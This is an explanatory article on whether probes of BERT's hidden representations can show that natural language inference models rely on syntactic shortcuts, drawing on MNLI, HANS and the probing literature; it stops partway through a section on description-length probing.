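# Whether probes of hidden representations reveal that natural language inference models rely on syntactic shortcuts

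## What are natural language inference, hidden representations and syntactic shortcuts?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Language models score well on the standard NLI tests, but a model can get many of the answers right by applying crude rules about the form of the two sentences, without using their meaning. Researchers have therefore turned to the activations inside such models, which are the numbers a model computes between receiving its input and giving its answer. It is an open question whether researchers can tell from these activations that a model relies on the crude rules.

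*Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning* (Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux, 2025) gives an example in which "The pupil was asked by the teacher" does not entail "The pupil asked the teacher", though the first sentence contains every word of the second. The same premise does entail "The teacher asked the pupil". A model that only checks for shared words will answer "entailment" for both and be right only about the second. We cannot tell from that correct answer alone whether the model understood the passive or just matched the words.

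### The task and its datasets

NLI usually has three labels. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if the premise leaves the matter open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to their annotators with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails "There are animals outdoors." It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", since the dogs cannot run and sit at once. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may well be true but adds details the caption doesn't give. The annotation rules in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on NLI in Hebrew, likewise make any unstated detail neutral, even if it is plausible.

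Entailment in this sense is looser than in formal logic. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean, and uses the term "entailment by democracy" where the labels come from the judgement of ordinary readers. Some pairs have no single right label. Bowman and colleagues mention a premise about a boat sinking in the Pacific and a hypothesis about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event and neutral if they don't.

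The pair about the pupil and the teacher is similarly ambiguous. It is strictly neutral, because the pupil could also have asked the teacher something in return, but many readers would take the premise to imply that the pupil did not. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) noticed this ambiguity in their own examples in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, so they used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, in HANS, the test set they built to catch models using crude rules.

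Bowman and colleagues' Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) has about 570,000 pairs, nearly all with photo captions as premises. Workers saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. This produced a large dataset with balanced labels, but the captions describe little beyond simple visible scenes. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, applied the same method to more varied text. Their Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) takes premises from ten genres of English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. Of its 433,000 pairs, 392,702 are for training and come from five of the genres. The development and test sets cover all ten genres, with a "matched" half from the five training genres and a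 "mismatched" half from the other five.

For every development and test pair, four further annotators chose a label, and the majority of the five votes became the official label. All five agreed on 58% of the pairs. A single annotator's label matched the official one 88.7% of the time, so a model with accuracy in the high eighties on MNLI agrees with the majority about as often as a single annotator does.

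### BERT and its hidden representations

Most of the probing work on this question uses BERT or one of its close relatives. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) designed BERT as an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and does not write text. BERT first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token using the tokens to its left and right, so the vector for "pupil" can differ between "the pupil asked the teacher" and "the teacher asked the pupil". The vectors at any layer are the model's hidden representations. BERT-base, the smaller version, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

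For NLI, BERT reads the premise and the hypothesis as one sequence, with a separator token between them. The sequence starts with a special classification token (CLS), which corresponds to no word in either sentence. This token's vector after the last layer, the CLS vector, represents the whole input. Because the layers mix information across the sequence, the CLS vector can encode information about how the two sentences relate.

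Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, without NLI labels. It is trained on two tasks. In one, the training program selects 15% of the tokens and hides most of them, and the model predicts the originals from the context. In the other, the model sees two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first or came from elsewhere in the corpus. The second task trains the CLS vector, but Devlin and colleagues caution that the vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the next stage. A low score from a probe of the CLS vector in a model that has only been pretrained is therefore weak evidence about what the rest of the model contains.

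The second stage is fine-tuning. A researcher adds a small output layer, the classifier head, and trains the whole network on labelled examples of the task. All of the encoder's weights can change at this point, along with those of the head. In Devlin and colleagues' design the head is a single matrix with one row of weights per label. If $c$ is the final CLS vector and $w_k$ the row for label $k$, the model gives that label the probability

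$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot c)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot c)}$$

and answers with the most probable label. For three labels and BERT-large, the head has 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 weights, against some 340 million in the encoder. A head of this kind can only cut the space of CLS vectors with flat boundaries. Any real analysis of the two sentences has to happen earlier, in the encoder.

Fine-tuning typically needs only a few thousand labelled examples, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for each of their tasks in at most an hour on a single Google AI processor. On the matched half of the MNLI test set, BERT-base reached 84.6% and BERT-large 86.7%. When Williams and colleagues released MNLI, their best network reached 72.3% after training on that data alone.

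These models are small by today's standards. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists fifteen notable open releases from one month in the summer of 2026. The largest has 952 billion parameters, about 2,800 times as many as BERT-large, and even the smallest, a speech model, is bigger than BERT-large. Most developers have also moved to decoders, which read from left to right and generate text. However, *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared encoders and decoders trained on the same data and still found encoders better at classification and retrieval.

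Researchers keep using BERT mostly because so much is already known about it. Its weights are public, and a large literature describes what its layers contain. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux chose it for a controlled experiment that others could compare with earlier probing work, and they accept that this choice strongly limits how far their findings generalize. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also uses the older set-up for comparison, fine-tuning BERT-base on MNLI with settings from earlier work and then testing it on HANS.

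### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on an incidental correlation in the training distribution, so it works on that distribution but fails outside it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which made the term common, illustrates this with a toy experiment. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position rather than appearance.

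At least three rules fit those training pictures: go by the shape, go by the position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three give the same answers on a test set from the same source, so finding out which one a network has learned requires data on which they disagree. The same problem occurs with real photographs. If the cows in a training set nearly always stand on grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

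Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by how a rule performs on new data, not by how the network works internally. Their definition also depends on what people intended, since nothing in the star and moon pictures makes shape rather than position the correct feature. Evidence from hidden representations therefore needs further argument to show that a model uses a shortcut.

### The three syntactic heuristics

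McCoy and colleagues proposed three rules, which they call syntactic heuristics, that an NLI model might learn from its training data. Each predicts entailment from the form of the sentences alone. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken run of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree, the diagram that shows how the words of a sentence group together. All the example sentences below are theirs.

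| Heuristic | A pair where it is right | A pair where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." → "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." → "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." → "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." → "The lawyer danced." |
| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran." → "The actor slept." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." → "The actor slept." |

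The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic. This is because a constituent is always an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run from the premise contains only the premise's words. The reverse does not hold. "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run in its premise but not a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and it was the senator who danced. "The lawyer visited the doctors" uses only the premise's words but does not appear there as an unbroken run. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore get all three pairs in the right-hand column wrong, whereas a model that follows only the constituent heuristic could still get the first two right.

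The lexical overlap rule depends only on which words appear, the subsequence rule also depends on their order, and the constituent rule depends on the grammatical structure.

A model has some reason to learn these rules from MNLI. McCoy and colleagues searched the training set for pairs that fit each heuristic and counted how often the official label agreed with it. (The lexical overlap row includes the pairs in the subsequence row, which in turn include those in the constituent row.)

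| Heuristic | Training pairs that support it | Training pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

The lexical overlap rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies, and the other two rules in about 95%. In 133 of the 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap rule, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with a second crude rule about negation and keep the first, so the exceptions discourage the shortcut less than their number suggests. Training rewards correct labels however the model arrives at them, which gives it little pressure to learn anything better.

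A model may learn something closer to a graded rule, in which more shared words make entailment more likely, than to the exact rules in the table. The 2,419 pairs to which the lexical overlap rule strictly applies make up about 0.6% of the MNLI training set, which seems too little data to teach a model a rule that governs its answers. Far more pairs would support a graded rule. Williams and colleagues count 30% of MNLI's pairs as having high word overlap, defined as more than 37%. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) uses a graded rule of this sort and calls a pair high-overlap if the share of its hypothesis words that also occur in the premise is above the median.

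A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden representations to see what information they contain. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) explain in *Beyond Accuracy* that probes are useful because a wrong answer about the pupil and the teacher can arise in two ways. The encoder may have failed to represent who asked whom, or it may have represented this correctly but the classifier head drew its boundary in the wrong place.

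## What does failure on the HANS test set show?

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) includes pairs, rare in MNLI, in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it. Models that score well on MNLI have often got most of these pairs wrong. McCoy and colleagues concluded in 2019 that such models had adopted the three syntactic heuristics, and researchers still interpret low scores this way. For example, *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), which tests the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2, takes poor performance on HANS to mean that a model is probably using the heuristics. That is a reasonable first guess, but other causes can produce similar scores.

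### How HANS is built

McCoy and colleagues generated the pairs from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for words. One template for the subsequence heuristic has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. Filling the slots gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran", where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Each of the three heuristics has ten templates, or subcases. The heuristic gives the right answer in five of them and the wrong answer in the other five. Each subcase has 1,000 pairs, so HANS has 30,000 in total, half of them entailment and half non-entailment.

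The three heuristics are nested, but the pairs for one heuristic never fall under a narrower one. Hypotheses in the lexical overlap part are never unbroken runs of words from the premise, and those in the subsequence part are never constituents of the premise. In principle, readers can therefore infer which heuristic a model follows from its pattern of errors.

Two controls rule out simpler explanations of a model's answers. First, McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine sensibly in either order. Otherwise a model could reject a sentence like "The book read the student" because books don't read, without comparing it with the premise. Second, they controlled for verbs that take several kinds of object. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model is unlikely to learn this if its training data contains "believe"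 only with a noun as its object. Every such verb in HANS therefore occurs at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant construction.

HANS has only two labels, but a model trained on MNLI predicts one of three. McCoy and colleagues therefore took the model's highest-scoring label and counted both contradiction and neutral as non-entailment. They also tried adding the probabilities of those two labels, which made little difference because the models nearly always gave one label a probability above one half. Merging the two labels before training gave similar results.

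### What the heuristics predict

A model that follows the heuristics should predict "entailment" for every pair in HANS. It will then get nearly 100% of the entailed half right and nearly 0% of the non-entailed half, for an overall accuracy of about 50%.

The overall figure is ambiguous on its own. Let $q_E$ be the share of entailed pairs that a model labels as entailment, and $q_N$ the share of non-entailed pairs that it wrongly labels as entailment. Since the halves are equal in size, its accuracy is

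$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}q_E + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q_N) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(q_E - q_N)$$

Any model with $q_E = q_N$ scores 50%, whatever the reason. Both shares are 1 for a model that follows the heuristics and 0 for one that always answers "non-entailment". Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, point out that a model guessing at random among the three MNLI labels will lean towards non-entailment, because two of the three labels count as non-entailment. It would get a third of the entailed half and two thirds of the other half right, so it would also score 50%.

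Separate scores for the two halves remove most, but not all, of this ambiguity. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so HANS has no low-overlap pairs for comparison. A model that answers "entailment" because of the overlap gets the same scores as one that answers "entailment" for any short, unfamiliar sentence about lawyers and actors.

### The results of 2019

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences and ignores word order. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence, and SPINN combines phrases according to a parse tree. The fourth model is BERT-base. The table's figures for the entailed half and for HANS overall are averages of the scores McCoy and colleagues give for each part.

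| Model | MNLI | Entailed half of HANS | Non-entailed: lexical overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 55% |

A model that applied the rules exactly would have scored zero on all the non-entailed pairs. DA and ESIM fit this prediction almost exactly. BERT fits it less well, and its successes varied by sentence type. It was right on 39% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs with a conjunction, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of those that merely swap subject and object. It rejected about half of the hypotheses taken from an "if" or "unless" clause, but none of those taken from the main clause of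 such sentences.

BERT also did better on the constituent examples than on the subsequence examples. Constituents are themselves unbroken runs of words, so a model that predicts entailment for every such run in the premise should do so for constituents too. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence examples may be harder, or that BERT had learned a broad rule with some exceptions.

People find HANS harder than MNLI too. Ninety-five crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of it, while crowd workers in an earlier study averaged 92% on MNLI. Three linguists who had not seen HANS before averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain why the models' errors were almost entirely on non-entailed pairs.

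### What else could cause the failure

A model might be unable to handle such sentences whatever its training data. To test this, McCoy and colleagues retrained the four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty subcases. BERT then scored 100% in every part of HANS, so its architecture can handle the task. DA still got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, as expected, since it takes no account of word order.

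The retrained models may have learned the templates rather than the grammar. McCoy and colleagues checked by leaving some subcases out of the added data, and BERT's results were mixed. It failed most clearly on passives. When the only passives in the added data were labelled non-entailment, BERT got 0% of the entailed passives right, and when they were all labelled entailment, it got 0% of the non-entailed ones right. Both times, BERT seems to have attached one label to passive premises in general, which is a new shortcut. A high score on HANS therefore does not prove that a model analyses sentences correctly, at least if its training data resembled HANS.

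A general tendency to answer "entailment" when unsure may also contribute. Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI training examples on which BERT had low confidence and corrupted 30% of their content words, for instance by inserting extra characters. This leaves fewer matching words, so a model that relies on overlap should answer "entailment" less often. Instead, BERT's accuracy rose by 18 to 36 percentage points on the entailed examples and fell by 10 to 29 points on the contradictions. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but more pretraining, shifted in the same direction. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the models relied on the remaining overlap once they could no longer detect subtler patterns. Alternatively, the models may default to "entailment" on odd input, and failure on HANS is consistent with either explanation.

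### Missing syntax or unused syntax

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) propose two rival hypotheses for why BERT might rely on word overlap. The Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis is that BERT's pretrained representations lack the syntactic information that the HANS pairs require. The Missed Connection Hypothesis is that BERT extracts this information but has not learned to apply it to inference, because so few MNLI examples show that it matters. The first hypothesis can be true for some constructions and the second for others.

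Some evidence already supported a missed connection. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same pretrained BERT did well at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a verb's subject from its object. But after fine-tuning on MNLI, their BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap the two. They thought fine-tuning was unlikely to have erased the distinction, because MNLI is so much smaller than the pretraining corpus.

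The hypotheses make different predictions about extra training data. If BERT already represents syntax, a few examples of one construction should be enough to teach it that syntax matters, and it should improve on other constructions too. If BERT does not represent syntax, it will need many examples of each construction.

Min and colleagues made the extra examples from MNLI sentences. In their most successful method, they took a hypothesis such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", swapped its subject and object to get "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the pair as non-entailment. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training set and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each amount. The baseline was 100 runs without added pairs.

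Adding 1,215 subject-object swaps to the training set raised accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap part of HANS from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. On the subject-object swaps in HANS, accuracy reached 100% with only 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the training set. Accuracy also rose on constructions that the added pairs did not contain. It went from 41% to 89% on sentences like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", where the wrong hypothesis is "The doctors saw the manager", and from 33% to 83% on sentences with relative clauses. A control with randomly shuffled words and random labels brought no improvement.

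The improvement did not extend to passives, where accuracy reached only 13%. Adding passive sentences to the training data produced an even lower accuracy of 1%. Improvements on the subsequence part were also much smaller, except in one subcase where accuracy rose from 2% to 50%. Min and colleagues conclude that the missed connection explains most of the lexical overlap failures, and that BERT may lack an adequate representation of passives.

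The added pairs all had high overlap and were labeled non-entailment, so they may also have trained BERT to predict entailment less often. Accuracy on the entailed lexical overlap pairs did fall, to about the same level as on the non-entailed ones. But if BERT scored the two groups alike, predicting entailment less often would lower accuracy on the entailed pairs by as much as it raised accuracy on the non-entailed ones. The gain was larger than the loss, so BERT must have been distinguishing between the two groups by the end of training, by syntax or some other cue.

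### Variation between runs

The baseline of 28% is an average of widely varying results. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained encoder and differed only in the initial weights of the classifier head and the order of the training examples. On the MNLI development set, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS, however, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

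| Subcase (all non-entailment) | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap: "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Preposition: "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" does not entail "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause: "The actors saw the author who the judge advised" does not entail "The author saw the judge" | 9% | 33% | 67% |
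| Conjunction: "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge" does not entail "The athlete saw the judge" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive: "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not entail "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

McCoy and colleagues first reported 0% accuracy on swaps, from a single run at the bottom of this range. Accuracy varied less on other parts of HANS. On non-entailed pairs, it ranged from 1% to 14% for the subsequence heuristic and from 3% to 24% for the constituent heuristic. On entailed pairs, it stayed above 90% for all three heuristics. The failure on subsequences and passives therefore looks like a stable result of fine-tuning BERT on MNLI, whereas the failure on swaps depends heavily on chance.

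Part of this variation comes from the way HANS is built. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained each of several models ten times. BERT-base averaged 84.7% on MNLI with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, and 62.3% on HANS with a standard deviation of 1.51. They split the variance of the accuracy into two parts. With $C_i$ equal to 1 if a run gets pair $i$ right and 0 if it does not, and with $N$ pairs in all,

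$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

The first term measures how much the answers to individual pairs vary, and the second measures how much they vary together. With the first term alone, the standard deviation on HANS would have been 0.10 points. Nearly all of the rest comes from pairs built on the same template, which a run tends to get right or wrong together. On these figures, a score on the 30,000 pairs in HANS is about as unstable as a score on roughly 130 unrelated pairs would be. One run is therefore weak evidence of what BERT generally learns from MNLI.

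The training procedure also affects HANS scores. Bhargava and colleagues found published scores for ordinary fine-tuned BERT-base ranging from 50.0% to 62.5%. They got 54% with a widely used training program and 69% with their own, using the same architecture and reaching nearly the same accuracy on MNLI. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports 52.4% for a BERT-base baseline, with 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs.

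Models trained on MNLI can score higher on HANS than they did in 2019 if they are fine-tuned for longer or are larger. BERT usually trains on MNLI for three epochs, or passes through the data, and *When Does Meaning Backfire?* notes that training for more than ten significantly improves its HANS score. Bhargava and colleagues cite earlier work explaining that MNLI contains a few examples like those in HANS, which the model learns late, and that longer training brings no benefit without them. Among larger models, BERT-large reached 72% and RoBERTa-large 80% with the widely used training program.

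### Moving the decision threshold

So far, a model's answer has been its highest-scoring label. We can instead count the answer as "entailment" only if the model gives entailment a probability above some threshold. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) varied this threshold for a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI. At 0.5, the model labelled too many HANS pairs as entailment. It could separate entailed from non-entailed pairs at a very high threshold because, although overconfident in entailment, it gave entailment a higher probability when that was the correct answer.

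This is hard to explain if the model uses only word overlap. Since the premise contains every word of every HANS hypothesis, such a model should assign about the same confidence to both halves, and no threshold would separate them. BERT's output must therefore depend on some other information. That information need not be syntactic, because the templates also differ in length and in telltale words such as "if" and "probably".

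A second round of fine-tuning moved the best threshold for HANS to 0.5. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues first trained a much simpler model on MNLI and collected the 63,390 examples that it never learned, or learned and later got wrong. After the usual training, they fine-tuned BERT again on these examples alone. Accuracy on HANS at the 0.5 threshold rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by 1.3 points. Fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen examples raised accuracy on HANS only to 63.6%.

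The threshold result suggests that some of the failure occurs in the last step, where the model turns a score into a label. Delbari and Pilehvar likewise argue that a model often performs worse on such test sets because the boundary in its classifier head is misplaced, not because it lacks knowledge. Moving the threshold has limited practical use, since finding the right value requires labelled examples of the kind that the model gets wrong.

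### Different runs, different strategies

Models with equal MNLI scores might have learned the same strategy to different degrees, or different strategies. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues investigated this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), using the 100 models from McCoy, Min and Linzen. They studied the loss surface, which gives the size of a model's errors on a dataset, here MNLI, for every setting of its weights. Training moves a model downhill on this surface until it settles in a low region, called a basin.

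To see whether two trained models share a basin, Juneja and colleagues mixed their weights. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of the two models, the mixture is

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_B$$

with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. They measured the loss of each mixture on MNLI. If it stays low all the way, the models lie in the same basin, and if it rises in between, a barrier separates them. The five runs with the best scores on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs connected well with each other, as did the five with the worst scores. Paths from one group to the other tended to cross a barrier.

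Grouping all 100 runs by the barriers between them gave two clusters. The smaller one, with 12 runs, averaged 9.6% accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, against 30.1% for the larger one. On MNLI the averages were 83.9% and 84.4%, respectively. Juneja and colleagues call the better runs "generalizing", but even these get most of the pairs wrong.

Scores on the constituent pairs are harder to interpret, because runs that did well on them tended to fall in the smaller cluster. Juneja and colleagues interpret this cluster as treating sentences more like unordered bags of words, and the larger one as sensitive to syntax and therefore more prone to the constituent heuristic. A model can only apply this heuristic if it recognizes constituents. On this reading, a higher score on the constituent pairs can be a sign that a run has learned less syntax, though a reader of HANS scores would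 assume the opposite.

Finding two clusters in one model doesn't show that models generally have them. The same method revealed no clear clusters in RoBERTa, which also did much better on the lexical overlap pairs.

### What behaviour leaves undecided

HANS is also only one test set. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) found that performance varies so much across out-of-distribution test sets that a fair evaluation needs several. For question answering, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (2025) reports that some of these sets measure shortcut reliance less well than an ordinary in-distribution test. The second round of fine-tuning by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues raised BERT's score on HANS but not on three other difficult NLI sets.

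More test sets would show more precisely when a model fails, but they might not show why. Suppose that BERT predicts "entailment" for the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". This label could have different causes. BERT's final CLS vector may contain no information about who visited whom. The vector may contain this information in a form that the classifier head does not use. Or the head may use it to lower the probability of entailment, but not by enough to change the label.

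Output probabilities can reveal the last possibility, as they did when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues moved the threshold, but they cannot distinguish between the first two. Retraining with extra examples, as Min and colleagues did, gives indirect evidence about those. But fine-tuning changes the encoder as well as the head, so the retrained model's success does not establish what the original model's vectors contained. Researchers have to examine those vectors to find out, and they have to change them and watch the output to learn whether the model uses what they contain.

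## What does a supervised probe measure?

A supervised probe measures how accurately a simple classifier can predict a label from a model's hidden representations. For NLI, the classifier usually predicts each sentence pair's label from a single vector. A high score may mean that the model has already separated the entailed pairs from the others, or that the probe learned to do so from its labelled training examples.

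### Fitting a probe

The researcher freezes the model's weights and runs labelled sentence pairs through the model. For each pair, the researcher saves one vector $h$ from one layer, such as the CLS vector. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these vectors and tests it on the rest.

The usual probe is logistic regression (LR). It has one weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant $b$, and gives entailment the probability

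$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used this formula to read from BERT's vectors whether a word is singular or plural. For three labels, the probe needs a row of weights per label, like BERT's classifier head. Training looks for the weights that minimize

$$L(w, b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1 - y_i)\ln(1 - p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

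where $y_i$ is 1 for an entailed pair and 0 otherwise. The sum is the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term penalizes large weights and so limits how closely the probe can fit the peculiarities of its training examples.

Two numbers per vector are enough to show how this works. Suppose that the training vectors are (2, 1) for an entailed pair and (−2, −1) for a non-entailed one. With all weights at zero, the probe gives both pairs a probability of 0.5, and the cross-entropy is 0.69. With λ = 0.15, training ends at about $w$ = (0.8, 0.4) and $b$ = 0. The entailed pair then gets 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.88. The non-entailed pair gets −2 and a probability of 0.12, and the cross-entropy has fallen to 0.13. The researcher now tries the probe on four held-out vectors:

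| Held-out vector | Correct label | $w \cdot h + b$ | Probability of entailment | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5) | entailment | 1.4 | 0.80 | right |
| (0.5, 1.5) | entailment | 1.0 | 0.73 | right |
| (−1, −2) | non-entailment | −1.6 | 0.17 | right |
| (1, −1) | non-entailment | 0.4 | 0.60 | wrong |

The probe's accuracy is 75% on vectors it was not trained on. Accuracy on the training vectors would be much less informative, because BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, and a flat boundary in that many dimensions can separate almost any 1,025 points, however they are labeled.

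### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling a probe's labels at random can show how much the probe achieves by itself. Delbari and Pilehvar did this with BERT's vectors and computed the boundaries again. Accuracy was about 56% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, and 48% on MNLI, where guessing gives 33%. They explain that a probe can exceed chance on random data when the vectors have many dimensions and there are few examples. That is true of the examples used to fit the boundary, but random labels cannot help a probe classify new examples, so they seem to have scored the shuffled probes on the data used to fit them. A rough calculation supports this, since a linear boundary fitted to 30,000 randomly labelled vectors of 768 numbers should classify about 56% of them correctly. The shuffled scores therefore show how well the boundary can fit noise, which on HANS is not very well.

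Shuffling the labels destroys every pattern in them, so it cannot detect when a probe has learned a real but irrelevant pattern. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a harder test. It probes ELMo, a language model older than BERT, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorize each word's tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

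| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large one can memorize nearly everything, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were the most selective, though even these memorized a lot. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents selectivity as the baseline for judging probe accuracy.

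The measure assumes that the vectors contain nothing relevant to the random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. The paper's probing method scored 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had indicated the opposite. A vector that makes a word easy to identify also makes the word's random label easy to learn, so some of the control score is due to the representation.

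An NLI probe needs its own control for whatever it could memorize. In HANS, all the pairs in a subcase have the same correct label, so a probe trained on HANS could get every pair right just by recognizing which of the 30 subcases it came from. Giving each subcase a random label would test how easily the probe can do that. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses similar controls for probes of a model's written reasoning, where a vector's position in the chain partly predicts its label. One control gives every vector at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes did better than this control. Shuffling within a HANS subcase would change nothing, because the labels there are identical. A researcher could instead train the probe on some subcases and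 test it on the others.

### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't show how much effort a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. In their setup, a sender has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver has only the vectors. If the probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9.

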